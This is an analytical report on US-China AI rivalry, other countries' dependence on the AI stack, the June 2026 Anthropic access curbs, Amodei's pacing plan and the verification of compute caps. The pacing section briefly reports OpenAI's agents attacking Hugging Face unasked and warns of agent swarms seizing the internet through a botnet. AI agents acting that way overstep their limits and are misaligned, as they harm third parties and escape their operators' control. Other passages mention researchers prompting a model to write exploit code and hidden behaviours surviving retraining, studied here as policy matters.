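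Chinese companies release capable models openly, so people outside the state and the large firms can have their own copies. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) connects American restrictions with Chinese work on models that need less compute. Universities and small companies can run such models more easily. A government can't switch off a copy on someone's own computer, though it can punish the user or restrict the sale of chips. Open weights also don't protect against a leader who keeps much stronger models private.

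American states have continued to regulate AI despite pressure from Washington. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in May 2026 that leading AI companies and the Trump administration had pushed for a single federal standard, arguing that conflicting state laws would hold companies back. But state laws on frontier safety had begun to resemble one another, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a bill in Illinois. The companies may prefer similar state laws to an uncertain fight for a federal standard.

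Courts have pushed back too, with less effect so far. In August the California judge ruled that the Pentagon's label for Anthropic was illegal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules War Department's designation of Anthropic as a national security*. The label under the other law remained in force, and a senior defence official insisted that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. The appeals court later sided with the Pentagon, so Anthropic did not get its military business back.

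Congress has been most willing to challenge the president when it thought he was too lenient towards China. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Commerce Department control remote access to American chips, but the Senate had not passed it by early December. Members of both parties were also investigating how restricted chips reached China and how the administration had enforced its own rules. Supervising the president was popular in these cases because of the rivalry, but the rivalry also gives legislators less reason to resist when he says he needs more secrecy or wider powers to stay ahead of China.

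## What the rivalry does to the power of other countries

Most other countries get their advanced AI from the United States, China, or both, but have no vote in either. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the two countries control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The rivalry gives each of them a reason to win foreign customers before the other does, but also reasons to cut customers off.

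### Dependence by layer

A country depends more on a foreign supplier if losing it would do more harm or replacing it would take longer. The harm and the replacement time both vary across the "AI stack", the layers of technology needed to build and use AI.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Effect of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | American designers using Asian and European manufacturers; Huawei | Installed chips keep working, but the country can't add more |
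| Cloud | Large American providers; Chinese ones such as Alibaba | Rented computers become unavailable at once |
| Models | American firms for the best closed models; Chinese firms for the best open-weight ones | A closed model stops at once; a downloaded one keeps running without updates |
| Applications | Software firms in many countries | The application fails if its model or cloud does, unless its maker can switch |

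Hosting computers domestically does not end a country's dependence on the United States. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that keeping data and compute on French soil might help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent a cut-off of American services.

Rhodium Group divides the AI stack into eight layers, from raw materials and energy to devices and applications, and thinks only China has a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency in all of them. Even the United States relies on allies for chipmaking, materials and electrical equipment. To become self-sufficient, a smaller country would have to reproduce the work of ASML, TSMC, Nvidia and a frontier AI laboratory, each of which took decades or enormous sums to build.

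*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, argues that no state outside the United States and China can secure independent access to every layer of the AI stack, however much it spends. Other states can only choose between kinds of "managed dependency", in which they pick their suppliers, use several where possible and negotiate the terms.

Späth thinks many governments are wrong to compete in training frontier models. Most countries can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without training their own frontier model, and running a ready-made model in government offices takes far less compute than training one. This argument is convincing for a tax office, which can manage with last year's model, but less so for the people defending a power grid, who need to find software flaws before an attacker with a newer model does.

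Using several suppliers helps only if they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of cutting a customer off in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. If both are American companies and the danger is an order from Washington, the chance of losing both could be close to 5%.

### The American offer

The US government wants other countries to buy the whole AI stack from American companies. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* lists reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries as one aim. The programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

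Groups of companies had submitted 78 applications by July (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups, each of which had to offer hardware, data services, models, security and applications (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). American diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu", and the sellers will get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

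Selection does not come with a contract, however. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts only 19 lead companies behind the 33 groups. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A full package is convenient for a country with few engineers, but it puts every layer under the same government's export law. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply with only the layers a deal requires, which may suit buyers who don't want everything from one country.

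Members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership launched in December 2025, cooperate on the supply chain behind these products, from minerals and energy to chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven original signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and a total of 25 by August 2026. India joined in February 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers see the partnership as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

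Thirty-five countries have signed a separate statement on AI. It commits them to favoring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The US may therefore gain some influence over both what its partners buy and how they govern AI.

The Gulf states are buying chips on a very large scale. The U.S. Department of Commerce has announced an agreement with Qatar to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, even $20 billion would buy 500,000 chips, more than McGuire's median estimate of Huawei's 2025 production.

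### The Chinese offer

China's offer can start with a free open-weight model that users can download and adapt to a local language or industry. Rhodium Group thinks this appeals especially to the many countries with little compute of their own.

Rhodium Group also expects China to become the default supplier of the wireless networks, sensors, robots and other equipment that connect AI to factories and infrastructure, particularly in developing countries that want to expand manufacturing. China tries technologies at home and then promotes international standards that suit its firms. This plan depends on access to foreign markets, so rich countries would weaken it if they agreed on network standards that excluded Chinese equipment.

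Chinese state lenders have helped finance such infrastructure for years. Senegal, for example, opened a national data centre in 2021 with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment, hoping to move government data off foreign servers. China has less to offer in AI chips, because Huawei can't make enough even for customers at home.

It is hard to tell how widely people use Chinese models. They lead in downloads on Hugging Face, but one download can serve a single student or a million customers. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies of all sizes were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. According to the news site The Record, their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. These examples show that prominent companies use Chinese models, but not how much they use them.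 The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years.

A model's share of requests can also differ from its share of spending. Rhodium Group describes companies that keep expensive frontier models for complex work and give routine tasks to cheap open-weight ones. If a company sends 80% of its requests to an open-weight model that costs a tenth as much per request as a frontier model, the open-weight model accounts for only 29% of the spending (0.08 ÷ 0.28). Chinese models could therefore be very common abroad while American companies still earned most of the money.

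### The access curbs of June 2026

The risk of relying on a closed American model became concrete in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The American order barring foreign nationals from both followed on 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by several accounts the order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

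Officials feared that hostile users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The company says that in its own tests, many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger. But if its results are correct, the order denied foreign customers an ability they could still get from a Chinese model.

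Americans regained access first. On 26 June the US government approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still discussing access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. The company also promised American officials dedicated staff and compute for testing, and earlier access to its strongest models, but its announcement gave foreign governments no comparable role.

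The immediate damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. The political reaction was much larger. Nolan reports that a British member of parliament, Al Carns, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The European Commission said such measures must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder. The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, defended the curbs as a way to protect infrastructure.

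European experts disagreed about what to do next. Some wanted huge joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the order. A promise from the American government would offer more protection, though the government could break it. Switching to another American developer was also risky. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

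The European Union continued to cooperate with the United States while the curbs were in force, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (25 June 2026) shows. On 3 June, the Commission had already proposed a "technological sovereignty" package, with an estimated €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud, AI and software. That is about $49 billion a year, less than a tenth of what four American technology companies planned to spend in 2026.

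One of the proposed laws aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, or 17% to 25% growth a year. Worldwide additions of AI computing capacity are growing about 2.5-fold a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because newer chips do more work in the same building, but Europe could easily meet its target and still see its share of the world's AI computing capacity shrink. The law firm Steptoe sees the aim as having alternatives and some market leverage rather than autonomy in every technology. Even that is uncertain, because the proposal would not bind private companies, as PYMNTS notes, and only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard.

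### What leverage other countries have

Several countries far less powerful than the US or China control steps in chipmaking that both rivals need. The Netherlands has the chip-equipment maker ASML, Taiwan has the chip manufacturer TSMC, South Korea makes most high-bandwidth memory, and Japan dominates the light-sensitive coatings used to make chips. Any of them could severely disrupt AI chip production.

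These countries would find it very hard to use this power against Washington. ASML's machines contain American parts, and Späth writes that the United States threatened to withhold those parts to press the Netherlands to refuse licences for exports to China. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* adds that Europe bargains less effectively because it has no cohesive chip policy. South Korea and Japan rely on American military protection, and a ban on memory sales to Nvidia would cost Korean companies some of their best business.

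Dutch and Japanese leverage is more useful for refusing American requests, since the United States has to persuade or coerce both governments to keep chipmaking machines from China. The MATCH Act would reduce their freedom to refuse by requiring allies to follow American controls.

Many Taiwanese think that TSMC helps protect the island by making a Chinese attack very costly for the whole world, an idea known as the "silicon shield". The United States and Germany have subsidised TSMC factories on their own territory, and each new one weakens the shield slightly, so Taiwan keeps the most advanced processes at home. Japan has put more than $16 billion of public money into Rapidus, a start-up that hopes to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips within the next fiscal year. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan would depend less on Taiwan, but the company would still need ASML's machines.

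Chokepoints can also disappear, and the Dutch would lose much of their leverage over Beijing if Chinese chipmaking machines became good enough. Späth reports that former ASML engineers in a Shenzhen laboratory have reverse-engineered an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, though it was unclear in June 2026 whether it fully worked. Since late 2025, Chinese chipmakers have had to use at least 50% domestic equipment when they add capacity.

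The Gulf states have energy and capital. Rhodium Group considers power supply and transmission the main limits on new data centres outside China, so a country that can provide both quickly has bargaining power. But the operator of a Gulf data centre needs new chips every few years, and Washington decides whether to license them. Washington has also tightened its rules for countries it suspects of passing chips to China. Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in March 2026 showed that data centres in the region are also vulnerable to attack.

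Middle powers might do better by working together. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool compute with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Epoch AI estimates that countries other than the US and China received 18% of the AI compute added since 2022, almost twice China's 10%. No coalition will include all of these countries, though, and American companies own part of that capacity. A joint negotiating position might be easier to achieve. For example, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could ask for protection against sudden cut-offs in return for helping to enforce American chip controls.

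### Whether open weights spread power

Developers cannot cut users off from a model whose weights are open. Open models tend to catch up with the frontier within months, which Späth calls a "rubber-band dynamic" and considers the great equaliser "for now". This lets countries use models they could never train themselves.

The protection weakens with time. If the time horizons that METR measures keep doubling every 3.6 months, then a year after a country stopped receiving new models, the latest ones could handle tasks about ten times as long as its own could (2^(12/3.6)). Its own model would work as well as before, but its competitors and any attackers would have much better ones.

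The supply of new open models could also shrink, either because developers stop publishing weights or because of American policy. If limits on remote access and distillation slow Chinese developers, the countries that use their open models will also get improvements later. Controls aimed at China could then make other countries more dependent on closed American models.

Running an open model still requires chips, and a country without enough of them has to rent a cloud provider's computers. Späth cites a forecast that running models will overtake training as the main source of data-centre demand by 2030, so this dependence may grow. The model's developer can also keep some influence, because users who retrain the model may not find every bias or hidden behaviour left from its first training.

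Open weights spread power mainly to countries that have engineers to adapt a model and computers to run it. South Korea or France could keep essential services running if foreign companies cut off their access to AI. A poorer country that runs the same model on a foreign cloud would lose it as soon as the provider closed its account.

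## Whether the rivals can slow down or reach agreements

Countries that depend on American or Chinese AI have little say in how fast it advances. That speed became a public dispute on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), asked the whole industry to slow down. The "pacing" he called for means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible while still training and selling models.

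### Amodei's plan

Amodei's first reason was that since about the summer, AI had been doing enough of the work of building its successors to make progress drastically faster. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were then too weak to show researchers what could go wrong, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

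His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, and find ways to verify it.

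Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The third step is the vaguest. In June the company had already suggested "a global coordination mechanism" and cited agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't think the call to slow down was genuine.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible American law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their abilities. The law's new element is a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days after training, and a government agency could extend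 it.

Suppose a laboratory has been using model A for its research and finishes a better one, model B. Today its researchers can immediately use B to develop model C. Under the proposal, they would keep using A for two or three months, so work on C would slow down but not stop.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it can still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait, and that it is moving more than 100 technical staff to those areas. Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

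These steps would delay dangerous AI by much less than a year. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days, which is still only between a sixth and a third of the time Amodei wants. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calculates that postponing the training run would delay dangerous abilities by two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Research continues in the meantime, so starting one run late causes little delay. Both estimates come from the same model of AI progress, built by the AI Futures Project, so they aren't independent evidence.

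### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Parrack assumes the safety case for pacing and argues that the United States would probably keep its advantage over China, because its lead in compute is worth several years and its lead in research only a few months. The pacing he considers would cap the compute that laboratories use for research but let them go on selling AI as before.

Pacing might not slow a laboratory down overall. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and has warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A laboratory that loses six weeks a year to such setbacks would make the same progress at a steady 88% of its top speed. Parrack also wants to use the time to protect American laboratories from spies, because a lead is of little use if China can quickly steal it.

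Parrack's main argument is that a leading American laboratory could have compute to spare. If it has 3.5 times the research compute of its Chinese counterpart and equally capable models, it could leave 71% of that compute unused and still progress as fast. If it used twice as much compute as the Chinese laboratory, it would progress about 1.4 times as fast and still leave 43% of its own compute unused. He then considers three ways the argument could fail.

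One is that export controls stop working. The table applies his estimate of research speed to other national ratios, assuming each leading laboratory keeps the same share of its country's compute.

| American to Chinese compute | Leading American laboratory's advantage in compute | Its research speed at full effort | Compute it could leave unused and still keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 14% |
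| 5 to 1 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 49% |
| 9 to 1 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 71% |
| 17 to 1 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 85% |

Rhodium Group's forecasts of the US lead over China in 2030 range from 3 to 1 up to 17 to 1. At the lower end, the United States would have almost no room to slow down. Slowing down is therefore easiest in the next few years, while Chinese chip production is still small.

China could also pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. If American companies had nine times as much compute as China, split equally among five laboratories, each laboratory would have 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project and could match it while leaving 44% of its own compute unused. If they had only five times as much, each laboratory would need all its compute to match the Chinese project. Pooling would be awkward because China's stock mixes Huawei and Nvidia chips that need different software, and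 because its companies need much of it to serve customers. Parrack's argument could still hold if China pooled its compute or if controls were weak, but it would fail if both were true.

Finally, the United States could fall behind by accident, for example by underestimating a Chinese model that nobody outside had seen. Suppose an American laboratory were two months behind a Chinese one and resumed work at 1.9 times the Chinese laboratory's speed. If their models were equally good, it would catch up in a little over two months (2 ÷ 0.9). But if a better model doubled the Chinese laboratory's speed, the American laboratory would never catch up at that rate. A government that paced development would need good intelligence on Chinese progress and a rule for speeding up again well before China caught up.

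### A gift to China?

Opponents of a slowdown fear that China would use the time to overtake the US. According to Parekh, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed the September essay within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia did not, and the US government called it a hoax.

The delay would be large compared with the American lead. If a 60-day wait delayed American developers by 126 days and had no effect on Chinese ones, a six-month lead would shrink to about two months, and a three-month lead would become a deficit of about five weeks. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. But Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy. The November rule on remote access may also slow them down.

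In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can restrain China in other ways and has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. To restrain China, Amodei supports three bills: the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines, the Chip Security Act on tracking chips, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say over chip sales to China.

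Lifland objects that a purely American slowdown can't be long enough, however large the lead, because he thinks researchers need many years, not one or two, to learn how to make superintelligence safe. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

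Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions whether a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei claims, calling the claim "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in one model would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would matter so little. If he is right, pacing is less risky than its opponents fear, but the case for controls on China is also weaker.

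### Companies that set their own rules

Anthropic can also abandon its voluntary measures. Parekh notes that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments. The company has loosened its safety policy before. Fortune (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended that change by saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company alone to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead. The revised policy promised transparency and matched rivals' safety efforts, but it bound Anthropic less than the old one.

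The reasoning behind that change still applies. Anthropic chose to wait 14 days, although Amodei recommends at least 60 for everyone, and The Straits Times links the difference to pressure from investors. The company had gone public only weeks earlier. Waiting also disadvantages the leader most. Anthropic waits only for models that advance the frontier, so the same rule would not require a follower that is only catching up to wait.

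Amodei hopes that other companies will copy good practices to attract staff and customers, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic has to stay near the front for this to work well, which encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei also asks for a law, which would address some of this problem by binding all frontier companies at once, though the companies would still know far more than the legislators who wrote it.

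### Asking China to cooperate while restricting it

In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This request drew more attention in Beijing than the rest of the essay. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Telecoms specialist Xiang Ligang pointed out that Amodei openly wants to widen the American lead, even though he accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

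Some Western critics agree. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War. Some Chinese engineers also distrust American AI companies. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who dislikes the race and expects AI to take over his speciality within a year. Liu keeps working because he thinks other companies would build the same models without him. He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI cheaply with everyone, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it.

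Pressure and negotiation can go together. In 1979, NATO decided to put new nuclear missiles in Western Europe and simultaneously offered the Soviet Union talks on limiting them. Soviet negotiators walked out when the missiles arrived in 1983, but the two sides signed a treaty in 1987 that banned that whole class of missiles. NATO, however, was willing to trade its missiles away. Amodei wants the United States to hold "the line on export controls" even while it negotiates, so China would have to accept limits without getting what it most wants in return.

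China might still agree to slow AI development for its own reasons. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the call for pacing as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this response probably reflects the state of relations with Washington and may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Export controls would not remove that incentive, though they might make Chinese officials slower to believe American warnings.

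### The antitrust obstacle

American companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay better products could be one. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the court would not let an industry defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

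Six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers allege the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Similar statements don't prove an agreement, since each executive could have been reacting to the same events. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing dates or limits with one another.

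Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. The antitrust experts questioned for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable because companies allowed to discuss the speed of research could easily move on to prices or customers, which would concentrate power in a handful of firms in the name of safety.

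A statutory waiting period would mostly avoid the problem, because companies obeying the same law don't need to agree with one another. But it would require a willing government. Leicht says that Trump has shown no interest in pacing and that some people think he could use antitrust law to stop it. Leicht also warns that if even one major developer stayed out, the risk would be almost as high.

### What the two governments have agreed

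In Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents. The White House account, relayed in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), matches the Chinese one in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) on this point. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) adds that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November.

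A channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. If an American laboratory's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But Xinhua's announcement doesn't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. A channel is also useless if one side doesn't answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

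The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ more. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main results of the trip, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). According to Xinhua's Russian-language report, Xi said the two countries should prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This statement is broader than Bessent's and does not mention the military.

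BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but it does not list any. It also says they discussed superintelligence, but it does not define the term. BigGo Finance is a market-news site, so it is a weak source for diplomacy.

These are political statements by two leaders, not treaties, and either could drop them without breaking a law. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the military pledge would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies each target and decides, or that an officer approves a list a machine has drawn up, which at 200 targets an hour would allow 18 seconds for each.

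The pledge goes further than one from November 2024, in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons but did not cover other military uses of AI. Neither pledge limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

### What a verifiable limit would require

A limit on AI development would need a way to catch cheating. The 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty let each side send inspectors to the other's bases and station them permanently outside a missile factory. AI is harder to check because the same chips can serve customers or train a dangerous model, and satellites can't detect software. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a call for tools to control the pace of development, but Singer describes the science of verification as nascent.

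A cap on research compute would require knowing how many chips each country has, where they are, and what they are being used for.

| Method | What it could establish | How far it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Each country's total compute | Outside estimates, but no shared register |
| Inspecting data centres | Whether declared sites match the count | Satellite pictures and embedded evaluators at Anthropic, but no inspections between the two countries |
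| On-chip reporting | Where a chip is and, in principle, what it runs | Location checks are feasible; checks on use are still at the research stage |

Chips are easiest to count at the factory, since so few factories make advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory. But an inspector would also need Huawei's production figures and a way to find the Nvidia chips already smuggled into China. Satellite estimates, such as Epoch AI's for the Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, are too rough to prove a small violation.

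Such a count could still catch a large hidden stock of chips. Suppose each side may use the equivalent of 500,000 H100s for research, and research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. A side that secretly added another 100,000 would speed up its research by only about 10%. To double its speed, it would need four times the permitted amount, which means hiding 1.5 million. That would fill more than 18 data centres the size of Horinger, and sites that large are difficult to conceal. The cap would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms get more out of each chip.

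Chips could report where they are and how they are used. In late 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that tracks a chip's location. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally save a record of a model's weights during training. Inspectors could later compare these records with the developer's account and rerun short stretches of the training to check that account. China would be wary of any such feature in an American chip. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20 chip, though Nvidia denied building any.

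Even working devices might not reliably distinguish research from ordinary use. In much of post-training, a model attempts a task thousands of times and learns from the successes, and those attempts look much like its work for customers. A waiting period is even harder to check from outside, because compliance depends on which model a company's researchers are using on a given day. Embedded evaluators could see that in the company's logs, but neither government is likely to give the other's inspectors such access soon. A cap on compute therefore seems a better basis for a deal with China than a waiting period or a test of dangerous abilities. Lifland also prefers compute caps, while Amodei puts more weight on the other two.

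### Whether an agreement would spread power

The terms of a cap would decide how it divided power between the two countries. Letting each use the same amount of compute for research would remove the American advantage there, while cutting each country's use by the same proportion would formalize the present gap. The great powers faced this problem with battleships in 1922, when they fixed the American, British and Japanese fleets at a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. The deal stopped an expensive race for over a decade, but Japan came to resent its smaller share and left at the end of 1936. China would probably resist any ratio based on today's compute, and the United States would probably resist an equal one.

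The United States and China could find it easier to agree on limits for other countries than for themselves. A slowdown would fail if a third country overtook them, so they would have reason to restrict chips, machines and perhaps powerful open models around the world. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was a similar arrangement. It recognised five nuclear powers, and the other members promised never to build nuclear weapons. India called the treaty discriminatory and refused to join.

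The Toda Peace Institute, which works on conflict prevention, argues that AI governance must extend beyond a coalition of democracies if the risks are as large as Amodei says. It wants the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on verification and the countries most exposed to the risks to help set the standards. It also wants a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would give other countries a formal say, but the United States and China would still own most of the chips and could ignore a ruling they disliked.

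An agreement would also shift power within each country. An agency that can lengthen a waiting period, or embedded evaluators who can report a violation, would check companies that now mainly regulate themselves. The same agency could favour firms that please the president, so it would need to publish its criteria and allow appeals. In China, inspections would give the party another reason to supervise laboratories closely.

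Countries that rely on open models could gain from a US-China agreement to slow AI development, even if they took no part in negotiating it. If open models stay four months behind the frontier and frontier progress slows by half, the gap in ability halves too. These countries would lose that benefit if Washington and Beijing also stopped developers from publishing the weights of strong models. The two governments have a serious safety reason to consider such a ban, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.
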